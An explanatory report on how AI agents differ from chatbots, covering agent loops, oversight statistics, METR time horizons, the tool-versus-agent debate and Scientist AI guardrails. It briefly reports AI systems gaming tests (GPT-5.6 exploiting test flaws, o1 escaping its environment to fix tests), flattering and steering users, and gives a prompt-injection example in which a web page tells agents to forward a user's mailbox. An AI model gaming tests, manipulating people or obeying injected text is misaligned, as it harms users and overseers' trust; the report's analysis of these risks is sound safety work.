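# Agentic AI and chatbots: the difference between a tool and an actor, and how governments define it

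## How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation by replying to each message and then waiting for the next. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal it has been given through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending email, and chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. Agentic AI refers to systems made up of one or more AI agents. Chatbots reached a mass public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and interest in agents rose steeply from late 2024. Governments have since begun to write guidance and rules for agents without a shared definition. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer for the in-house laboratory of France's data-protection authority, notes that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, listed around ten competing definitions in February 2026.

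In this report, a tool is a system that affects the world only when a person uses its output, and an actor is a system whose own choices of action take effect without a person carrying them out. Neither term implies anything about consciousness or legal status. Engineers also use "tool" to mean a function that an agent can call, such as a web search or an email program. Calling such a function a "software tool" helps avoid confusion.

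### From text to action

Inside both chatbots and agents sits a language model, a program that produces a continuation of the text it receives. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

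$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

and a surrounding program picks one of them, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or so of these rounds. Text is all that ever comes out. The model by itself cannot open a file, and after its last token it does nothing until some other program calls it again.

A chatbot adds a small amount of ordinary software to this process. The software keeps a transcript, adds the person's new message with a label for who wrote it, and has the model continue the transcript with a reply. Then it waits. When the next message arrives, the software gives the model the whole transcript again, which is why the model appears to remember what came before. ChatGPT began as little more than this. According to Darous, the first version was only a language model; OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023, memory of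 earlier conversations from February 2024, and in June 2025 support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a model operate other companies' applications. A product can therefore become more like an agent while keeping the same name.

To make the same model act, a developer puts descriptions of software tools into the text that the model receives. The model can then produce a line in an agreed format that names a function and supplies the details, for instance a search of a mailbox for the words "train ticket". The surrounding program recognises the line, runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Stripped down, this agent loop looks as follows:

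```
text = goal + descriptions of the software tools
repeat:
    action = model(text)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(action)      # if permissions allow it
    text = text + action + result
```

The model "chooses" an action only in the sense that its continuation names that action and the program then carries it out. *An Agentic AI Primer*, written for British colleges and universities by Jisc, which runs their shared digital services, calls the same cycle "Think-Act-Observe", though its author worries that "think" might suggest some sort of intelligence. The programmer Simon Willison says more briefly that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes with approval.

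Two further parts, memory and permissions, determine what the loop can do, and neither requires any change to the model. In the simplest case, memory is the growing text that holds every action and result so far. Many systems also store notes between runs, such as a user's preferences. Permissions determine which accounts, data and software tools the system may use. Jisc explains that in ChatGPT's agent mode, the model operates a temporary virtual computer and cannot reach the user's own device or files unless somebody connects them.

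Ordinary software has also acted for decades without a person reading every step. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, in its December 2025 version, uses an online shop to show what is new about agents. Conventional shop software creates an order, adds the items, takes the payment and passes the parcel on for delivery, always in the order its programmers set. An agent doing the same job has a set of capabilities, each described in plain language, and the model chooses among them as it goes. It might compare prices, back-order a missing item, or offer a different price for a later delivery. The guidance acknowledges that programmers could write all this flexibility by hand, but the code would become harder and harder to maintain. Agents have their own typical failure, however. If a developer mistakenly describes the pricing function as a weather forecast, the model will call it to find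 out about the weather.

### One request, handled twice

Suppose a passenger arrives 47 minutes late and writes: "Claim a refund for my delayed train."

A chatbot explains how such refunds work and may draft the claim. The passenger does everything outside the chat window, which means finding the operator's website and the ticket, logging in, filling in the form and submitting it. If the chatbot gave the wrong deadline or invented a form, the passenger discovers the mistake on the website.

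An agent with access to the passenger's email and a web browser receives the same sentence as its goal. A plausible run goes like this:

| Pass | Action the model chooses | Result | Who stands between output and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the mailbox for the ticket | A ticket with two reference numbers | Nobody |
| 2 | Look up the train's arrival time | 47 minutes late | Nobody |
| 3 | Open the operator's claim page | A login screen | The passenger, who logs in |
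| 4 | Fill in the form with one of the numbers | An error message: wrong number | Nobody |
| 5 | Fill in the other number | The form accepts it | Nobody |
| 6 | Submit the claim | A confirmation | The passenger, if the agent asks for approval; otherwise nobody |
| 7 | Declare the task finished | A summary for the passenger | The passenger reads it afterwards |

The user steps in at pass 3 because, Jisc reports, the makers of most browser agents have chosen to hand control back at a login. Whether the user also steps in at pass 6 depends on a setting. Only pass 6 looks like an act with consequences, but pass 1 has already put private correspondence into the text that the model works on, which in most products means sending it to the servers of the company that runs the model.

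A model can produce nearly the same words in a chatbot as in an agent. A chatbot displays "Submit the claim for £38" as advice to the user, whereas the software in an agent loop submits the claim when the model produces the same words in the agreed format.

### Three meanings of "without prompts"

People often say that agents work "without prompts" or "without human input". They may mean that the system had no starting prompt, so nobody set the task; that it needs no follow-up prompt once somebody has set the task; or that it takes a particular action without first getting a person's approval. The refund agent had a starting prompt, needed no follow-up prompt, and may or may not have needed approval before it sent the claim.

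Nearly all current agents have a starting prompt, though it may have been written long before a given run. In one of Jisc's examples, a student tells a system to log in to a learning platform every day and look for new assignments, so one instruction starts a whole term of runs. An incoming email or another agent can also trigger a run, but somebody configured that trigger. An agent that took up a task without an earlier instruction or configured trigger would be doing something its owners did not intend. Incidents in summer 2026 in which agents went beyond their instructions have made this more than a theoretical worry.

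People buy agents to work without follow-up prompts, and most agents can do so for a while, but they still stop to ask questions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the complex tasks, it also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it.

Agents vary most in whether they need human approval to act. Claude Code asks for consent to each action by default, but users can switch this off. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Thes​tatement "agents act without human approval" is therefore true of only some sessions, even when the product, the model and sometimes the user are the same.

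### Five test systems

Five simple systems represent most cases, and readers can test any definition of agentic AI by checking which of the five it includes.

| System | What starts it | Follow-up prompts | Approval | Does the model choose actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) A chatbot answering from training alone | A person's message | One for every reply | Nothing to approve | No |
| (B) A chatbot that searches the web when asked | A person's message | One for every reply | Usually none for a search | Only search terms and pages to read |
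| (C) A fixed script that sends a model-written reminder every morning | A timer | None | None | No, only the wording |
| (D) An assistant that books travel but asks before paying | A request for a trip | Now and then | Before payment | Yes |
| (E) A coding agent left for hours with access to a live system | A task | None for hours | Usually none within its permissions | Yes |

System A is clearly a tool, and system E is clearly an actor. In the description of E, a "live system" is one that real customers or staff are currently using, not a test copy.

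The reminder script, C, passes all three tests of working "without prompts", since on any given morning it has no starting prompt, no follow-up prompt and no approval. No one reads its message before it goes out. But the model in it chooses no action, and the script always sends one message at the same time, whatever happened the day before. Jisc would not count C as agentic, because it follows a predefined workflow. Jisc takes the same view of a Microsoft product that reads invoices and enters them into a finance system along a fixed path, though Microsoft uses the word "agent" more freely. A definition based only on the absence of a person would include C and probably a good deal of other office software.

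B is also hard to classify, though less so. It runs a software tool and may repeat the loop two or three times before it answers. But a search changes almost nothing outside the conversation, and a person still has to act on the answer. Darous puts the boundary at the ability to change the state of outside systems, which would make B a chatbot. D is an agent by this test even though it asks before paying, because it may already have held seats, created an account or sent passport details to an airline.

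### What acting changes for safety

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the reader can catch it on the screen before acting on it. In the agent loop, the program carries out each action as soon as the model produces it, and people find out later, from a log or from the consequences. Jisc warns of agents that send information to the wrong service or misread a web page in a way a human user would notice. Asking for approval lets a person catch mistakes before the program acts, but it works less well as tasks get longer. In a large sample of agent actions, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions from the simplest tasks and 67% of actions from complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People don't want to approve several hundred steps one by one, and anyone who has to will probably stop reading them partway through.

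Some actions also cannot be undone. The passenger can withdraw a mistaken refund claim but cannot unsend an email to the operator, and a coding agent cannot restore a database it deleted if there was no backup. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the 998,481 actions in its sample irreversible, but that is still roughly 8,000 actions, and the percentage does not measure how bad the worst of them were.

Agents can also mistake text they read for instructions. In the pseudocode above, the goal, the model's past actions and the results from software tools are all combined in a single text. Developers label the parts and train models to give more weight to the user's instructions, but the model may still follow a command contained in a web page or an email. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker who wanted the passenger's letters could hide an instruction on a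 web page about train delays for any visiting agent to forward the mailbox to a certain address. According to Jisc, models are getting better at resisting such attacks, but there is no clear resolution. How much damage an injection can do depends on the system's permissions. The searching chatbot, B, may give its reader a false answer or include private information in a search query. The coding agent, E, could do more damage because it can change things.

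The last difference is quantity. A chatbot waits for its reader after every reply, so it produces text at the pace of a conversation. An agent keeps working without waiting, and one person can run many at once. By the middle of October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Daily agent activity per researcher had risen from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 such days, or about 46 hours. OpenAI's researchers are hardly typical office workers, and a person can check results without watching each step, but nobody reads everything the agents do at that volume.

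### How errors add up

A task of many steps offers many chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and if errors on different steps are independent of one another, the chance that it gets through $n$ steps without a mistake is $p^n$. Twenty steps at 95% reliability give

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so an agent that is right nineteen times out of twenty finishes such a task about 36% of the time. At a hundred steps the figure drops below 1%. Working backwards, to finish a twenty-step task nine times out of ten an agent would need about 99.5% reliability on each step.

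Sceptics often cite this calculation, and it is a fair warning, but it gives only a rough forecast because it treats every mistake as impossible to correct. The agent loop adds the result of each action to the text the model works from, so that text often contains evidence of a mistake and the model can try something else, as the refund agent did between passes 4 and 5. If the model corrects four out of five mistakes, the share of steps with uncorrected mistakes falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing twenty steps rises to about 82%.

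Errors are not independent either. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, all six attempts at a task (the number METR now makes) would have the same result for only about 3% of tasks. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular things a model cannot do, which trying again does not fix.

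Tests may also overstate how well an agent recovers from mistakes. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of METR's method, quotes a list by METR's own researchers of ways their tasks differ from real ones, including that very few of the tasks punish mistakes. An agent that breaks something in a test environment can usually try again, whereas a mistake on a live system may disrupt a company's payroll.

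### How long agents work alone

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The researchers pay professionals to do a set of tasks and record how long they take, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

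where $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, since at $t = h$ the formula gives one half.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported. The interval is wide because a model that solves nearly all the hardest tasks leaves few failures for locating the curve. The February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem, at 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher asking people to take the word "noisy" seriously. The May entry came with a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks.

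The "16 hours" figure describes how hard a task is, and METR says it is wrong to read it as the time an agent can spend working alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a sixteen-hour task may take one an afternoon or less. The tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. The human times are for skilled people new to the project, so an experienced employee would need less time. A 50% horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how one counted the runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task.

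METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

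Agents' work inside companies looks less impressive than either version of the chart suggests. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own staff's use of coding agents, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four human hours on their own, and 35% of tasks of four to eight. Both shares had at least doubled since March. Agents managed 79% of jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These figures imply that agents have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two or three hours, whereas in METR's tests they have an even chance at tasks that take a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He is right about the gap, though the two measures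 do not cover the same tasks, and OpenAI's researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve. Benchmark designers can also make models look more or less capable through their choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a set of professional tasks, from chip design to law, that the research firm SemiAnalysis built to be very hard.

Anthropic's study of February 2026 is the best evidence of how long people leave agents alone, which none of these figures measures. The study drew on two sources. The first was the random sample of 998,481 actions already mentioned, each a single call to a software tool by an agent that a customer had built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the company cannot link one action to the next. The second was a set of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, which the company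 can follow in full. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and no researcher read them.

A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened a little. The growth did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that models could already handle more independence than their users gave them. Turns lasting hours, like those of the coding agent in System E, made up fewer than one in a thousand. But the data covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out agents that run unattended in the background.

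In the sample of single actions, 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. The true share with human involvement is probably below 73%, because the researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Close to half of the actions were software engineering. The data covers one company's models and ends in early 2026. Use has kept growing, and in a later study Anthropic put the average Claude Code user at 20 hours a week.

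The finding most relevant to policy is that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed, and uses it to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. This interpretation is plausible for software, where users can run the code to see whether it works, but weaker elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that in fields such as law or medicine, checking the output can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also sells the product, and a rule requiring approval at every step would make it considerably less attractive.

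## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

In 2012 GiveWell, which evaluates charities, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). One reason was that he thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool".

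The Institute expected a very intelligent machine to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to act to maximize that score. It hoped to work out an acceptable utility function in advance. Karnofsky thought this far too risky. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

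His alternative was modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent share their first step, which is to calculate the action $A$ that does best on some measure $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A \mid D).$$

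They differ in the second step. An agent carries out $A^*$, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. In code the difference is one line:

```
best = highest_scoring(actions, data)

show(best)         # a tool ends like this
carry_out(best)    # an agent ends like this
```

Karnofsky argued that neither step of the tool version instructs the program to make anything happen in the world. The program might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. He also thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, since most software he knew of already worked this way.

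Some critics had told him that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could work from the data it had, or use a short list of safe actions such as queries to a search service, and ask a person about anything further. System B, the searching chatbot, fits that description. He added that people could later drop particular review steps once these had worked as intended. Removing review steps one at a time eventually turns a tool into an agent. Experienced users of Claude Code do much the same when they switch off approvals.

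### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He did not claim that intelligent machines must be agents. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To plan better than people do, a machine needs a model of the world, a grasp of what its user wants, a way of searching for plans and a way of explaining them.
2. Each of these can fail dangerously, even if a person carries out the plan.
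3. A powerful tool therefore needs much the same safety research, by much the same specialists, as a powerful agent.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A route planner cannot examine every route, so it uses computational shortcuts to find a good one, and the route it finds depends on the shortcuts it uses. Harder problems need more than shortcuts. Anyone can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine able to beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which goes well beyond scoring a list of options.

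The second premise depends on the machine's explanation. The full reason for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions, which no player can read. Designers would therefore want the machine to choose explanations that people understand, so it would select its words for their effect on a reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

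A milder version of this problem has since appeared in chatbots. Developers reward models for answers that people like, and the models have learned to flatter. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat this flattery as a current example of an AI system steering people in ways its developers did not intend. It arose without anyone giving the chatbots power to act. Karnofsky's inference that a system which only displays results has no reason to mislead holds for Google Maps, because programmers wrote its scoring rule, but not for a system that has learned what to display from people's approval.

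Yudkowsky also disputed that most software waits for a person before acting. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, all without human input, because human advice would not be worth the time and effort needed to get it. He is right about most programs, but these choose among a few options that their programmers foresaw. They resemble the reminder script, C, more than the coding agent, E, so we can learn little from them about how people will use systems that choose their own steps.

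### Branwen's argument from competition

The independent writer Gwern Branwen had a different objection, which was that tools would lose out to agents even if they were safer. The argument of his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* can be set out in four steps:

1. Agents are better than tools at any job that involves acting.
2. Companies and governments compete, so they will adopt whatever works better.
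3. A system that learns to choose actions also gets better at answering questions, because it can choose what to read, what to calculate and when to stop.
4. Confining AI to tools is therefore not an effective way to make it safe.

Whether the first premise is true depends on how long checking takes. Approving one payment takes the user of the travel assistant, D, a few seconds and may prevent an expensive mistake. Approving every step of E's work could take longer than doing the work. But the agents that OpenAI's researchers use often cannot finish a task on their own, so leaving the person out helps less than it appears to in a demonstration.

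Competition has the strongest evidence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the labs' interest in agents to business sense and users' wishes. Supporters of building tools agree, the best known of whom is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes companies and countries racing to build agents, and cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars.

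Karnofsky considered an early form of this objection. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent to gain an advantage would also ignore the Institute's safety theories, and that security was needed to stop such people. He was picturing someone who defied conventional wisdom, but the largest AI companies now sell agents as ordinary products. Competition leads companies to build agents under present rules, though they might not under different ones. Bengio and his co-authors accept that competition has this effect and conclude that countries need to coordinate. They think coordination would be easier if a safer kind of AI could supply many of the same benefits.

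The third premise is about half right. System B can answer questions about yesterday's news that System A cannot, and a model that can run code can check its own arithmetic. But reading and calculating change almost nothing outside the conversation, so Branwen's premise is a good reason to let a system browse and a much weaker reason to let it send messages, make payments or delete files. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, a stage of training that involves no actions. Developers have since added more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a score, and this has brought practice closer to Branwen's view.

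*Tools want to become agents* makes a further argument that does not depend on competition. The best plan makes good use of the available resources, and the AI system itself may be its owner's most capable resource. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner let it carry out the plan. Despite the essay's title, this could happen without the tool wanting anything, as long as its owner follows good advice.

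### How a tool becomes an agent

Karnofsky's proposal relies on programmers being able to make software show a recommended action instead of carrying it out. Anyone who can call the model can reverse this change by writing an agent loop, which is code that carries out the model's outputs and feeds the results back to it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn even their own deliberately passive design into an agent this way, on purpose or by accident.

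In spring 2023 hobbyists used two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, to turn OpenAI's models into agents without changing the models themselves. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. It had the model do the first task, suggest new ones based on the result, and reorder the list, then repeated the process. Auto-GPT could also search the web and write files, and it asked for approval before each command unless the user switched on a "continuous mode". Delegation Risk Framework's *The Strong Tools Hypothesis* describes such programs as adding persistent goals to a model that has little agency of its own.

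These early agents were not very useful. They tended to repeat themselves or drift from the goal, and many users gave up after an evening. It was easy to connect a model to the world but hard to get it to take twenty sensible actions in a row. Since then, developers have built the loop into their own products and trained models to work in it. The connection is as simple as it was in 2023, but the models are far more capable.

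The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims that training for effectiveness itself makes models behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But a model can do that only if someone has already given it a way to run commands. The case is evidence of how an agent may use its permissions, but it is not much evidence about whether a system without permissions would acquire them.

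Tools are easy to turn into agents, which is a bigger problem for a policy of building only tools than anything in Yudkowsky's reply. A developer can release a model that only answers questions, and a customer can take an afternoon to add the loop that makes it an agent. Such a policy would have to cover the surrounding software and its permissions as well as the model.

### Services with narrow jobs

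The engineer Eric Drexler defended the tool side differently in his 2019 report on "Comprehensive AI Services". He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with long-term aims. Each service would have limited time and resources to do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Even developing better AI could be divided this way.

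Drexler's proposal gives up less usefulness than Karnofsky's because its services are allowed to act, though they have no aim beyond the task at hand. Drexler does not dismiss the dangers of agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of concerns about them "is assumed, not debated".

Developments since 2019 have only partly matched this picture. Many companies split work among specialised agents, but the same general model may both write code and book travel, and people readily give it open-ended goals. Connecting bounded services can also remove the benefit of limiting each one. If one service sets tasks, another carries them out and a third judges the results, the combination may behave like system E even though none of the services would do so alone.

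### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is the most developed modern version of the tool idea. The 2025 paper names three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the actions to giving probabilities, and remove the goals. One part of the system proposes explanations for what people have observed, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

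The 2026 paper explains how training is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A story in which a robot begs not to be switched off is recorded as something a person wrote, and the predictor learns to explain why people write such things rather than to write them itself. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property called consequence invariance. This rules out the kind of scoring behind Yudkowsky's example of the patient, since nothing the patient did after reading the answer could improve the predictor's score.

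Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In simplified notation,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Before any training, the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

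Those figures are illustrative, and the strength of the case depends on the real ones. The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and that $C$ is modest because nothing in training pushes towards harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but no one has measured either quantity for a working system. The paper also sets out what separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

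*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum critique, doubts that the design would avoid the failures expected of agents and questions how a system could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 paper partly answers the second objection. Under the 2025 plan, the system could make forecasts about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence, so that it could not, for example, choose an election forecast for its effect on voters. The 2026 version may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but those effects never feed back into its current training. The first objection remains open, since the 2026 paper acknowledges that a goal-seeking process could in principle form inside the network without its verbal explanations revealing it. The paper argues, however, that such a process would need a pattern of coordinated errors that is difficult to sustain.

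Much of the interest in Scientist AI now concerns its use as a guardrail, a check that can block a risky answer or action. Suppose the predictor puts the probability of some harm at $p_1$ if the action goes ahead and $p_0$ if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold fixed in advance. If an action would raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the action and a threshold of 3 lets it through. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic program that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, while independent checks and operational controls would cover the rest of the system. This is close to system E with a cautious adviser attached.

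LawZero, which Bengio helps to lead, is the nonprofit behind the research and presents this as a main use. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the predictor ideal for monitoring other companies' most advanced systems, and says that agentic extensions are a direction of LawZero's current research. Separate code that people can inspect would carry out any searches or other actions. LawZero is building a tool that can also go inside an agent, whereas Karnofsky wanted tools instead of agents. The bound does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, deliberate misuse, prompt injection or honest mistakes, which together account for much of what can go wrong with E.

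### Two kinds or one scale

Karnofsky used "tool" to claim both that a system pursues no goals of its own and that it leaves a person to carry out anything it suggests. Either claim can be true of a system when the other is false. A chatbot trained to please may steer its reader even though it cannot act, and the reminder script, C, acts every morning without pursuing any goal.

Theories differ on what makes something an agent. In decision theory, an agent is something that makes choices, and a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likewise focused on whether a thing behaves intentionally. Principal-agent theory, from economics, is instead about delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, who has different information and incentives and works out how to do it. Chess programs are good examples of agents under the first two accounts,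 and travel assistants are good examples under the third.

Even having a goal can be a matter of degree. The 2025 Scientist AI paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image-sorting program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference among the categories, but it acquires one if its designers give one category twice the weight of another. If they gave that category only 1% more weight, it would be odd to say that the program had become a different kind of thing.

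Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They list four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
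- *Goal-directedness*: how far it behaves as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or involve predictions a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the searching and selecting itself, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. The five test systems compare roughly as follows:

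| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Chatbot, training alone | Some: it decides how to answer | None: a person must act | Some, if trained to please | Little |
| (B) Chatbot that searches | Some | Slight: only searches | Some | Little: a few searches |
| (C) Reminder script | Very low: only the wording is open | High: nobody reads the message first | Very low | None |
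| (D) Travel assistant | High | High until payment | High | Some: bookings must fit together |
| (E) Coding agent | High | High | High | High |

C is the useful case because it scores as high as E on directness and close to zero on the rest. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator, have autonomy but no agency. They add that calling a system agentic does not reduce its builders' responsibility.

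Directness of impact matters most to the difference between a tool and an actor. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four features, notes that a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can break into a website itself. For any single action, it is usually clear whether a person stood between the model's choice and its effect, but the answer can differ from one of a system's actions to the next. The travel assistant, D, is an actor when it holds a seat and a tool when it waits at the payment page, and its user may be able to change a setting so that it no longer waits there.

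## What House of Commons documents say agentic AI is

The House of Commons has not adopted a legal definition of agentic AI. Parliament's researchers, select committees and ministers write about agents in Commons documents, often without explaining the word. The most useful account is in a minister's written statement of 7 September 2026, where people give an agent a task and it decides on its own how to carry it out. But the minister was describing a set of incidents and did not offer this as a definition.

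### Whose words they are

A definition binds courts and regulators once Parliament puts it in an Act, which normally needs the agreement of both Houses. A statement in any other parliamentary document has only the authority of the person or body that wrote it. In a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, the House of Lords Library, the upper house's research service, noted that the UK had no legislation specific to AI.

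The House of Commons Library briefs MPs impartially, explaining subjects without recommending policy. It writes research briefings on broad subjects and debate packs for single debates. Its pack "Debate on AI safety" came out on 9 December 2025, the day before MPs held the debate in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where they can discuss a subject but cannot vote on it. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, gives the motion as "That this House has considered AI safety", which records only that a discussion took place.

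Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that report in their own name, and most of them examine the work of one government department. The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026 as House of Commons paper 684. The number identifies the report in a series and does not mean that MPs as a whole agreed with it. Ministers speak for the government when they answer MPs' written questions and make statements to the House.

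Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, an article on the Treasury Committee's report, describes agentic AI as something that, "unlike generative AI can make decisions and take autonomous action". This description is probably the journalist's own, though it could easily be mistaken for the committee's. It appears, without quotation marks, in a sentence reporting that the Financial Conduct Authority, a City regulator, had told Reuters late in 2025 that banks' race to adopt agentic AI created new risks for retail customers. The article attributes several recommendations to the committee, including stress tests for market shocks set off by automated systems, but no definition of agentic AI.

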